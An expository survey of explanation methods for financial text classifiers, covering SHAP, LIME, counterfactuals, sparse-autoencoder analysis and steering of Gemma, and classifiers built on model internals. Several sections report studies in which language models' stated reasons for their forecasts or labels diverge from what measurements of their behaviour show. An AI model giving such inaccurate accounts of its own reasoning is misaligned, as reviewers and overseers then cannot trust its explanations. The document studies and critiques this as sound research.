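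Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell this model from one that simply added 0.125 for "loss" and 0.375 for "narrowed". They might conclude that the model treats "loss" as mildly good news and expect a probability of about 0.43 for "Operating loss", when the model actually gives 0.10.

### LIME's local approximation

LIME fits a simple equation to a complicated model's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. For a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, collects the model's output for each shortened version, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then finds the best-fitting equation in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and that amount is the word's score. The user can limit the equation to a handful of words to keep it readable.

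The headline has only four versions, so LIME's equation is easy to work out. Suppose the full headline has a weight of 1, each version missing one word has ½, and the version missing both has ¼. The best-fitting equation then adds 0.23 for "loss" and 0.48 for "narrowed". If all four versions have equal weight, it adds 0.125 and 0.375, the same as SHAP. The model's outputs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the user's choice of weights. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, and they derive a weighting that reproduces SHAP's scores for any number of features.

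Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful equation of this kind if features interact strongly even near the original input. The user can still measure the gap between the equation and the model. With the unequal weights, the equation gives 0.73 for the full headline and 0.01 for the version with neither word, while the model gives 0.80 and 0.30. On longer texts, LIME can try only a sample of the possible deletions, which is one of the sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

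| Method | "loss" | "narrowed" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word from the full headline | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| LIME with the unequal weights | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Add the word when the other is absent | −0.20 | 0.05 |

All four rows describe the same model, and none contains an arithmetic error. They differ because each method calculates a different quantity from the four probabilities. A reader therefore learns very little from a word's "attribution score" without knowing which method produced it.

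### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. They generally look for the smallest sufficient change, but several different changes may work, and an applicant may find a varied list more useful. The applicant can act on the explanation without understanding the model, because it concerns facts about the applicant rather than the model's internal logic.

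"Operating loss widened" and "Operating profit narrowed" each differ from the original headline by one word, and both are bad news. If the model labels both negative, it must be combining the noun and the verb, which the SHAP and LIME scores could not show. The edited headlines are also normal English, whereas deleting words produces fragments such as "Operating narrowed", which the model may handle differently from real headlines.

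Counterfactuals are less complete in other ways. The refused applicant learns that £45,000 would have been enough, but not whether paying off a credit card would have worked too, or how much weight the model gave to anything else. Someone also has to choose which changes to try.

### Hiding a field in a loan application

Attribution methods need a way to remove a feature, which is harder for a loan application than for a headline because most conventional credit models expect a value in every field. A language model, however, can read the application as a list of items such as "age:50", so a researcher can leave one out.

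In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) use this approach with a small DeepSeek model that they fine-tuned on tables. They remove whole fields because deleting smaller pieces could turn an age of 50 into 0, which changes the record instead of hiding the age. For each case, they run the model on up to 800 subsets of fields and measure how much its probabilities change.

To test the scores, Chaudhary and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring fields first and tracked the probability of the original label. On income and heart disease data, the probability fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in order of their importance to XGBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees. This is good evidence that the scores find fields the model responds to. But the test deletes fields just as the scoring method does, so it cannot show whether the model handles an incomplete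 record as it would a complete one. The scores also have no direction, because the method measures only the size of each change and then sets the lowest score to zero, so a reviewer could learn that an applicant's debt mattered but not whether it counted for or against the applicant.

The more common approach fills the hidden field with values from other records. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in terms of the model's expected output given the features that are present, but the usual shortcut treats features as independent, which loan features are not. The amount, interest rate and term largely determine the monthly instalment, so an application with another borrower's interest rate and the original instalment may describe a loan that could not exist. The model's output for that loan still goes into the score. Leaving the interest rate out avoids the contradiction but may not hide it, because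 the other three fields still imply the rate.

Cost is another obstacle. An application with 21 fields has 2,097,152 possible subsets, so researchers always work with a sample.

### Checking models' accounts of financial data

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) used SHAP to check whether language models can describe how they use financial data. They tested four open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks.

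| Task | Records | Share of records in the predicted class | Numeric features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company go bankrupt? | 7,027 Polish companies | 3.9% | 20 |
| Will the borrower repay the loan? | 79,206 loan applications | 80.3% | 12 |
| Will the employee's licence expire? | 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong | 2.1% | 15 |

Each model read one record at a time, without training examples, and replied with a probability. The researchers estimated SHAP scores for 250 records per task. They used four random orders of the features rather than every possible order, and filled hidden fields with values from five typical records. In the loan example, this took about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls for each application. The whole study took roughly 1.32 million calls.

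AlMarri and colleagues found the overall direction of a feature's impact by correlating its values with its SHAP scores across the 250 records. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and the rest as neutral. In a separate prompt, they named the feature and asked the model whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. A second version also asked for a brief explanation. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the SHAP direction, averaged over the three tasks.

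| Model | Direction only | Direction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Random guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time. Asking for an explanation raised every model's average, but the benefit was less consistent than AlMarri and colleagues suggest. Agreement fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and task. For Mistral on bankruptcy, it dropped from 35% to 20%.

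The study covers only 47 numeric features per model, so luck could account for much of the variation. A model that guessed would usually score between 20% and 47%, and the range is probably wider because many of the features overlap. Gemma did better than guessing, and none of the other models did clearly better or worse than guessing. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that such models cannot identify a feature's impact on classification, but it would be fairer to say that Gemma is often wrong about it.

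### Why the answers and the scores may differ

The prompt was about the feature's general impact on the task, not the models' own decisions. It showed no record and mentioned no earlier prediction. A model could correctly describe how debt usually relates to bankruptcy and still use the debt figures in the records badly. A reviewer who took that answer as a description of the model's behaviour would be misled, but the answer would not misreport a decision, because the prompt was not about one.

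The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, a positive impact should mean that a higher value makes bankruptcy more likely. But a model might label high retained earnings positive because they are good for the company. AlMarri and colleagues show that Qwen and Mistral each labeled their most important bankruptcy feature positive, although its SHAP scores fell as its value rose. The researchers suspect that words such as "profit" in the feature names swayed the answers. Misinterpreting "positive" would produce the same result.

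In the loan task, by contrast, the class to predict is repayment, so both readings of "positive" coincide. When the prompt asked for explanations, average agreement across the four models was 52% on loans, compared with 36% on bankruptcies and 40% on licences. With only 12 loan features, this is only weak evidence that the ambiguity lowers agreement, but rewording the prompt would be an easy way to test whether it does.

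The models were also poor at the tasks themselves. AlMarri and colleagues measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of the predicted class above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.67. The paper describes performance as consistently above chance, but Llama and Qwen scored below 0.5 on licences. Poor predictions do not excuse the models' wrong answers about their own methods, since a bad forecaster can still describe its method accurately. But if a model barely responds to a feature, the direction that SHAP finds may be mostly noise. Stronger models might both predict better and describe their methods more accurately, much as GPT-4 could identify the rules it was following when GPT-3 could not.

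The SHAP scores may be wrong too. Two of the bankruptcy features divide current assets by short-term liabilities, one after subtracting inventory and the other after subtracting both inventory and customers' unpaid bills. A company with plenty of cash will tend to have high values for both, and SHAP must split the credit between them. The scores also rely on four random feature orders, a tiny sample of the possible ones, and AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that different background records or more computation could change the scores.

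Random variation in a model's answers would add more error. The SHAP score for "loss" is half the sum of two differences, so it combines four outputs. If the random errors in those outputs are independent, the score varies as much as a single output does. Variation as wide as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found in GPT-4o's ratings of one review could easily make a score of 0.125 negative. Averaging repeated answers would reduce this error, but ten repetitions would increase the number of calls per application from 440 to 4,400.

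Low agreement therefore shows that the model's answer or the SHAP direction is a poor guide to the model's behaviour, but not which one. For a more direct test, a researcher could ask the model, after a particular prediction, whether the applicant's income had raised or lowered its estimate. The researcher could then change the income, adjust any fields that depend on it, and see which way the estimate moved.

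### Comparing language models with LightGBM

AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP scores with those of LightGBM, a widely used model that combines many small decision trees. They ranked the features by importance for each model and used Kendall's tau to measure how similar the rankings were. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.04 for bankruptcies, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The SHAP directions matched for 55% to 60% of the features, compared with 50% expected by chance.

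This comparison does not depend on the models' own explanations, so the wording of the prompt about features cannot explain the result. The language models seem to use the data differently from LightGBM. That alone does not make them worse, because two models can rely on different features from an overlapping group and still make similar predictions.

But LightGBM was also more accurate on loans. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested it on the same collection of loans and found a ROC-AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for three language models. Combining LightGBM's predictions with those of Gemma, the best of the three, lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.70, so Gemma's different use of the data added nothing useful.

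The models' explanations matched their SHAP scores better in the credit study. It asked a clearer question, whether a feature would affect the application positively or negatively, and looked closely at two features. All three language models answered that a high debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. Their SHAP scores mostly agreed, but a high ratio raised Gemma's estimate of repayment. The answers about the borrower's credit sub-grade also matched the scores. However, these are two of the best-known signs of credit risk, so a model could give the right answers from general knowledge. These results are compatible with the much lower agreement across all 47 features.

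A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. The language models' direction seems more sensible, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. But LightGBM also had the sub-grade, its most important feature, which already reflects much of that risk. Its score for the interest rate may describe only what the rate adds once the sub-grade is known, so the score is not evidence that loans with higher rates are easier to repay.

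### Disagreement between attribution methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen attribution methods contradict one another. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

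Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on data that included 1,000 German loan applicants and a large collection of news sentences. For the news sentences, they compared each method's list of the 11 most important words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists. The classifier was an older type, so this figure may not apply to large language models. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no rule.

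In a more recent credit study, SHAP and LIME identified mostly the same important features but ranked them differently. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a combination of five conventional models on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features. The rank correlation among those eight was 0.43, too low to rule out chance with so few features. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Some of the difference may come from the samples, because the researchers used SHAP to explain 100 applications and LIME to explain only 50.

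Pratama and Tseng also consider the direction of income's effect close to a coin flip, because income's SHAP score had its more common sign in only 53% of applications. This is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because the signs could split almost evenly even in a perfectly consistent model. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a SHAP score is the feature's weight multiplied by the gap between its value and the average. If higher income always lowered the predicted risk by the same amount per dollar, applicants with above-average incomes would have negative scores and those with below-average incomes would have positive ones. Correlating scores with feature values, as AlMarri and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

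Their finding about previous defaults is more troubling. Whether an applicant had defaulted before ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, although it was one of the strongest predictors in a simple linear model. Pratama and Tseng explain that the lender's own loan grade, which ranked second, already takes previous defaults into account. A list of reasons based on the scores would probably leave out the default, even though it had affected the decision through the grade.

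Turning scores into prose can introduce new errors. Pratama and Tseng gave the scores for one applicant to a small language model, Microsoft's phi-2, and asked it to write a short explanation. The applicant had requested $92,000, a full year's income, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The explanation left out the loan amount, which had by far the largest score. It instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture, although the scores showed that all three lowered the predicted risk. One case with a small model doesn't show how often this happens. A program could have caught all of these errors by comparing the text with the scores, and Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing any explanation that fails such a check with a standard template.

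### Asking a model to name the important words

Tan, Cheung and colleagues at American Express estimate that SHAP or LIME takes 100 to 1,000 model calls for each label. Far fewer calls would be needed if a model could name the words that mattered. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), they tested whether models choose better words after writing a counterfactual. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B labelled 100 texts from each of three collections of product and film reviews. In the basic version of the test, the model gave a label and listed the most important words. In the others, it also rewrote the review with as few changes as possible to reverse the label, and used both texts to choose or revise its list.

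To score a list of words, Tan and colleagues blanked out those words and told the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. They then checked whether the model's label changed. When they blanked out one word in short film reviews, GPT-4o's label changed in 62% of cases without a counterfactual and 69% with a counterfactual. The rates were 44% and 46% for three words in long film reviews, and 69% in both conditions for one word in product reviews. The seven-point difference on short film reviews could be a real improvement or chance.

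The test is also lenient. The model can fill a gap with anything, including "not", so the label may change even if the missing word had little influence on it. Blanking out random words would show how often this happens, but Tan and colleagues compared only words that the model had chosen. They also used reviews, which are usually easier to classify than financial news. Their results suggest that counterfactuals may be a quick way to find words worth testing, but they are not strong evidence that a model can identify which words determined its label.

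### Finding irrelevant and forbidden inputs

Attribution scores are most useful to a reviewer when they show that a classifier relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

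Removing many of the misleading words from the training data raised accuracy on the websites to 69%, although accuracy on the original kind of message fell to 89%. Anyone who compared the two classifiers only on the original kind of message would therefore have chosen the worse one. People with no training in machine learning could also improve the faulty classifier by marking irrelevant words in LIME's explanations. Reviewers could use the scores to find misleading words, just as Loughran and McDonald used word counts to find "mine". A reviewer could see that the contribution of "Posting" should have been close to zero without knowing exactly what it was.

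In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to call an animal a wolf if there was snow behind it and a husky if there was not. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

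A reviewer of financial labels could look for company names, dates or standard legal phrases with high scores. In the earlier example of a retailer whose name decided the label, a high score for the name would have raised suspicion, and substituting other retailers' names would have confirmed it. For large collections, the reviewer could compute scores for a few hundred labels and investigate any suspicious word that often scored high.

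The same approach works for inputs that a firm must not use. The Hong Kong licence data that AlMarri and colleagues used include gender and nationality. If gender had a high score, the reviewer could switch only that field in several hundred records and count how many predictions changed.

A low score is much less informative. Gender could influence a prediction through other fields, such as length of employment, just as previous defaults influenced Pratama and Tseng's model through the loan grade. Deleting the gender field would bring its score to zero but leave that influence in place. The reviewer would have to compare the model's predictions and errors for men and women to detect it. This requires a record of each person's gender but no attribution scores.

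## Inside a language model reading financial news

Attribution scores such as SHAP relate a model's output to its input without examining the computation in between. Researchers who can download a model can also record its internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, while it made economic forecasts from newspaper articles. They compared the recordings with the reasons the model gave, then altered its internal state to see whether its answers improved.

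### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gemma splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. For each token it keeps a list of 3,584 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. The model has to represent far more than 3,584 concepts, so it spreads each concept over many numbers and reuses those numbers for other concepts. This makes the list almost meaningless to a human reader.

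A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. The entries are called features. Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder that Google DeepMind had already trained for Gemma, with 131,072 features, or about 37 for every number in the original list. Training one takes four steps:

1. Researchers run a large collection of text through the language model and record the residual stream at one layer, in this case layer 20. The language model itself does not change.
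2. An encoder multiplies each recorded list by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. The results are the features' activations.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of 3,584 numbers. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's activation and adds them all up.
4. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following quantity as small as possible:

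loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here r is the original list and r̂ is the rebuilt one, so the first term measures what the autoencoder loses. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an earlier application to trading and sentiment analysis, describes a variant that penalises the total size of the activations instead of their number.

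An invented example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the autoencoder had three features: "bonds" with the direction (1, 0), "jobs" with (0, 1) and "risk" with (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could then rebuild (3, 4) perfectly as either 3 units of bonds plus 4 units of jobs, or 5 units of risk. The penalty is lower for risk because that version uses one feature instead of two. This preference is usually sensible, since most passages are about only a few things. But the later layers of the model might still use the two numbers separately, as bonds and jobs, in which case the shorter description would be wrong about how the model works.

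### Giving the features economic labels

Features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask another language model what the passages have in common. With general text, this produces many labels about cooking or sport, which are no use to an economist. Chen and colleagues instead started with 46 topics, such as Leverage, Monetary Policy and Risk Aversion, which they grouped into five themes. They had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic, then measured how strongly each feature responded to each topic's phrases.

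A feature's score for a topic is its average activation on that topic's phrases, multiplied by the share of its above-average activation that falls on the topic. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 6 for Fixed Income, 2 for Yield Curve and 0 for the other 44 topics. Its overall average is 0.17, so it exceeds the average by 5.83 for Fixed Income and 1.83 for Yield Curve. Fixed Income's share is 76%, so its score is 6 × 0.76, or about 4.6, compared with 0.5 for Yield Curve. The feature therefore gets the label Fixed Income.

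Chen and colleagues then dropped features that responded to too many topics. Within each topic, they kept the highest-scoring features until these made up 80% of the topic's total score. This left 7,278 features, or 5.6% of the original number.

The procedure uses no real news or share prices, so knowledge of later returns cannot affect the labels. However, it only compares the 46 topics with one another. A feature that responded strongly to recipes and weakly to phrases about Inventory could be labelled Inventory, because the procedure includes no phrases about cooking. The feature the researchers later used for risk aversion is a mild example. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes it as "avoidance and caution in various contexts", which would also cover a warning about icy roads. The cutoff for dropping features is also fairly loose, since a feature can respond to roughly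 ten topics and still pass.

To test the labels, Chen and colleagues asked Gemma for three finance or economic concepts while increasing the activation of one feature at a time. Features labelled Derivatives produced words such as "option", "call" and "straddle", while those labelled Governance produced "board" and "succession". The words fitted the label for nearly every topic. This is good evidence for the features they tested, but they tested only the top three for each topic, at most 138 of the 7,278 features. The prompt also asked for financial words, so the test could not show whether a feature had a broader meaning. Having people read real articles that strongly activate a random sample of features would test whether the labels are accurate more generally and whether they are too narrow.

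### One article, two questions

In August 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the bank BNY Mellon had lost a client, VanEck, whose exchange-traded funds it serviced. These funds trade like shares and often track an index. The article also mentioned that the bank was cutting about 200 jobs. Chen and colleagues gave the article to Gemma with 14 questions, each asking whether the news would raise or lower a particular economic quantity.

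The question changed which of the article's topics were most active. When it was about the S&P 500 share index, the most distinctive topics were Passive Investing (12% of the extra activation), Equity Markets (7%) and Asset Allocation (5%). When it was about employment, they were Human Resources (15%), Unemployment (5%) and Mergers & Acquisitions (5%).

"Extra" activation is what remains after two subtractions. The researchers first subtracted each feature's average activation for the same question across all 2019 articles, so that the word "employment" alone would not make employment features stand out. They then subtracted the article's average across the 14 questions and set negative values to zero. The percentages therefore describe what was unusual about each combination of article and question, not what Gemma used to answer. The researchers chose the article as an illustration and do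 not claim that it is typical.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of the result to a brain scan of someone performing different tasks is slightly misleading. Gemma processes text from left to right, and the prompt puts the article before the question, so the article's words must produce the same activations whichever question follows. The activations can differ only at later tokens, where the model combines the question with what it has already processed.

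### From activation to contribution

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so Chen and colleagues also measured how sensitive the answer was to each feature. The prompt told Gemma to reply with P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain. They took the probabilities of the first two replies and calculated the model's preference for an increase:

ℓ = log [ p(P) / p(N) ]

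The gradient, g, is how fast ℓ rises as a feature's activation, z, increases slightly at one token. The feature's contribution to the forecast for one article is its activation times its gradient, summed over the tokens:

contribution = z₁ × g₁ + z₂ × g₂ + … + z_L × g_L

L is the number of tokens. If a feature has activations of 4 at one token and 2 at another, with gradients of 0.10 and −0.05, it contributes 4 × 0.10 + 2 × (−0.05) = 0.30. Without the feature, ℓ would be about 0.30 lower, so the feature multiplies the odds of P over N by about 1.35. Even a very active feature contributes nothing if its gradient is zero.

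The main advantage of using gradients is speed. A single backward pass through the network computes them for all features and tokens, whereas SHAP needs hundreds of model calls for each record.

A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and the formula assumes that the effect stays proportional as a feature's activation falls to zero. This first-order approximation can fail when features work together. Suppose Gemma had one feature for losses and another for shrinking amounts, and labelled "Operating loss narrowed" positive only because both were active. If the effect depended on the product of the two activations, the formula would give each feature full credit for it, much as deleting one word at a time did. If either of two features would be enough alone, both might get almost no credit. The researchers could have checked by switching off the features with the largest contributions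 and running the model again, but they report no such comparison.

For each forecast, they grouped the contributions by topic and theme. The table shows the leading theme and its largest topics for three of the 14 quantities.

| Forecast | Leading theme | Theme's share of contributions | Largest topics, as shares of the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on AAA bonds | Financial Markets & Instruments | 31% | Fixed Income 60% |
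| Real consumption | Macro-Finance & Economics | 34% | GDP 48%, Quantitative Easing 24% |
| Real nonresidential investment | Corporate Finance | 61% | Investments 48%, CAPEX 21% |

(CAPEX is companies' spending on buildings and equipment, and AAA is the highest credit rating.)

An economist might well choose the same topics, but relevant topics do not guarantee a good forecast. From 2000 to 2021, Gemma's forecasts for nonresidential investment had a correlation of 0.59 with professional forecasters' predictions. For the AAA bond rate, the correlation was only 0.09, although Gemma drew heavily on features about bonds.

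The shares cover only the 7,278 labelled features, so they add up to 100% however much the other 123,794 features affected the forecast. They also exclude whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. None of the 46 topics is specifically about whether news is good or bad, a distinction that could easily matter when a model has to choose between an increase and a decrease.

### Checking the model's stated reasons

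Chen and colleagues used these measurements to test Gemma's self-explanations. In a separate prompt, they gave it each article and the list of 46 topics, and asked it to select the relevant topics, assign them weights adding up to 100, and make a forecast. For each of the 14 quantities, they averaged each topic's stated weight and the size of its measured contribution over the whole period, then correlated the two averages across the 46 topics.

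For ten quantities the correlation was statistically significant. For the other four it was not:

- state and local government consumption
- real residential investment
- the three-month Treasury bill rate
- the AAA bond rate

With 46 topics, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 10% level, the loosest the researchers use. In their abstract, they call the result a "stark disconnect" between the model's internals and its explanations. In the main text, they are more measured and describe even partial agreement as remarkable, which better fits ten significant results out of 14.

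It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from bad explanations, because the way contributions were measured may also matter. Contributions can be positive or negative, and the researchers averaged them over all the articles in a month before discarding the sign. If Fixed Income raised the forecast for half the articles and lowered it equally for the rest, its measured contribution would be zero even though it affected every forecast. The stated weights are always positive, so they cannot cancel out. A topic's measured score is also a weighted average over its features, not a total, so a topic that affects the forecast through hundreds of features doesn't score higher for having so many. Discarding the sign for each article before averaging would prevent the cancellation, and adding up the features would account for their number.

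The two accounts also come from different prompts. Gemma replied with a single letter when it made the forecasts that the researchers measured, but it had to consider a list of topics before forecasting when it stated its weights. Considering the list may have changed how it arrived at the forecast.

Agreement would not prove much either, because Gemma could state sensible weights from general knowledge of economics. To test this, the researchers could have asked an economist or a different model to guess Gemma's weights. If the guesses matched the measured contributions as well as Gemma's own answers did, Gemma's answers would add no evidence about its internals.

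### Correcting a forecast for 2008

Changing a feature is stronger evidence than observing it. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream and let the remaining layers continue from there:

new r = r + α × d

Here d is the feature's direction and α the strength of the change. The prompt stays the same, and so do the model's parameters.

Chen and colleagues used steering on the worst of Gemma's 14 forecasts. Its predictions for the three-month Treasury bill rate, which the American government pays on short-term loans, had a correlation of −0.40 with those of professional forecasters. Most of the mismatch came from the 2008 financial crisis, when Gemma predicted rising rates and the professionals expected them to fall. The researchers gave the model one sentence about a crisis caused by the housing bubble and asked for a forecast with a brief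 explanation. The explanation it generated was that anxious investors would buy Treasury bills, "increasing demand and pushing up their rates". In fact, higher demand raises the price of a bill and lowers its rate. The explanation also omitted that central banks usually cut rates in a crisis.

The researchers then increased the feature most strongly associated with Quantitative Easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to push down interest rates. The model now predicted a lower rate, with the explanation that central banks would cut rates to stimulate the economy. When the researchers applied the same change to every article from 2000 to 2021, the false spike in 2008 disappeared and the forecasts closely followed the professionals' revisions.

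This shows that the feature can affect the forecast, but it is weaker evidence that too little attention to central banks caused the error. Any feature associated with falling interest rates might have lowered the forecast if the researchers had increased it enough. The steered explanation doesn't mention demand for Treasury bills, so Gemma may still have the relationship between demand and rates backwards. The feature's label also looks too narrow, because the steered explanation is about ordinary rate cuts, not bond purchases.

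The researchers chose the feature after they had seen the error and knew the right answer. A harder test would fix the feature and the steering strength in advance, then try them on later news, including some from 2022, when the Fed was raising rates quickly. If steering simply pushed forecasts down, it would make the 2022 forecasts worse.

Gemma's written explanation was useful here in the same way as ChatGPT's paraphrases of the Fed, because it made the mistake visible.

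### Making headline labels less optimistic

The second intervention concerned labels for company news. Chen and colleagues gave Gemma 2,108,120 short Reuters alerts from 2015 to 2024, all published outside trading hours, and asked it whether each was positive or negative for the company's share price. Gemma labelled 67.6% of them positive. The researchers took this as a sign of optimism and steered a feature that Neuronpedia associates with positive sentiment and appreciation.

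| Steering strength | Positive labels | Average return, positive labels | Average return, negative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

They also simulated a portfolio that each day bought shares with positive news and bet against those with negative news. Steering downwards raised the portfolio's annualised Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) from 4.24 to 4.51.

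That does not mean that the labels became more accurate, because no human readers labelled the alerts, and a high share of positive labels may be right if companies announce more good news than bad. As the strength went from 0 to −100, the share of positive labels fell by 9.2 percentage points. The averages in the table imply that the alerts that lost their positive label had a mean return of about 0.3%, almost the same as the mean for all alerts. They seem to have been middling news rather than bad news that Gemma had mistaken for good.

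The difference between the average returns for positive and negative labels also shrank, from 1.89 to 1.72 percentage points, and it was smaller at every downward strength the researchers tried. If the portfolio's returns followed the same pattern, the higher Sharpe ratio must have come from lower volatility. Volatility may have fallen because the portfolio bet against more companies, which spread its risk.

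Chen and colleagues chose the strength by trying several values on the same data, so part of the improvement could be luck. The results changed smoothly with the strength, which makes luck less likely, but testing the chosen strength on news from 2025 would be more convincing.

Changing the prompt worked much worse than steering. When the researchers told Gemma to be less optimistic, it labelled at most 0.2% of alerts positive, and the Sharpe ratios at the two most extreme settings were 0.28 and 1.67. A simpler method than either would be to require a higher probability before counting a label as positive. The researchers could have done this, since they had access to the model's probabilities and describe steering as moving the threshold for a positive label. If it produced the same improvement as steering, an economist would not need an autoencoder to reduce optimism, and could use any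 closed model that returns probabilities.

### Side effects of prompts

Researchers can also use steering to check whether a prompt changes more than it should. Chen and colleagues told Gemma to be 100% more risk-averse and had it choose between a share fund and government bonds. The feature activations for Risk Aversion rose most, but activations for other topics, including Beta and Passive Investing, also changed. The largest of these side effects was about half as big as the intended change.

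Such side effects can change answers that have nothing to do with risk. When Gemma was offered two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million, it switched to the $7 million one once the instruction to avoid risk became strong enough. Under direct steering, it chose the $12 million project at every strength tested. In text classification, a researcher who tells a model to label headlines like a cautious investor may likewise change more than the model's caution.

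The comparison of side effects is slightly biased in favor of steering. The researchers changed the residual stream at the same layer where the autoencoder measures it, so a change to one feature will appear to have little effect on others there. The change may still affect other concepts in later layers, which they did not measure. The evidence from the two projects is stronger because it comes from comparing the model's final choices.

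### A simple classifier on the internal state

Researchers can use a model's internal features to label texts without naming those features. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fed the internal state of a small open model directly into a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting categories. The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, compressed to run on an ordinary computer.

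They put each text into a prompt that asked for its label, but ignored the model's reply. Instead, they took the 4,096 numbers in the final layer just before the model turned them into a word. Such a list is called an embedding. For two categories, the regression calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆e₄₀₉₆))

where p is the probability of one category, e₁ to e₄₀₉₆ are the numbers in the embedding, and the a's are weights that the regression learns from texts with human labels. (The e with the exponent is the constant 2.718.) A penalty keeps the weights small, because with so many numbers and so few texts, some numbers will match the labels by chance.

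| Task | Regression, 100 labelled texts | Llama 2's own answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial phrases | 81% | 31% | 82% |
| Hawkish, dovish or neutral | 58% | 43% | 67% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 80% | 62% | 77% |

Llama 2's answers on financial phrases were about as accurate as guessing among three labels, but its internal state contained enough information to nearly match GPT-4. Similarly, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) found in *Revealing economic facts* that a linear regression on open models' internal states estimated economic statistics, such as local unemployment and companies' total assets, better than the models' written answers did. A wrong answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information.

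Central bank stance was harder to classify. Even with 400 labelled texts, the regression reached only 63% and never matched GPT-4. The comparison dates from late 2023, so newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.

Training the regression requires labelled texts, but anyone who prompts a large model should also label some to check it. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a model gets 75% of 100 texts right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 18 percentage points wide. With 250 texts, it is still 11 points wide. A researcher who has labelled enough texts to measure a large model's accuracy properly usually has enough to train the regression.

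Buckmann and Hill call their classifier explainable, in a limited sense. Anyone can inspect the regression's weights, but they apply to 4,096 unnamed numbers, so reading them would not help. The explanations are attribution scores, computed by deleting one word at a time. These scores were fairly stable when the researchers trained the regression on different samples of texts.

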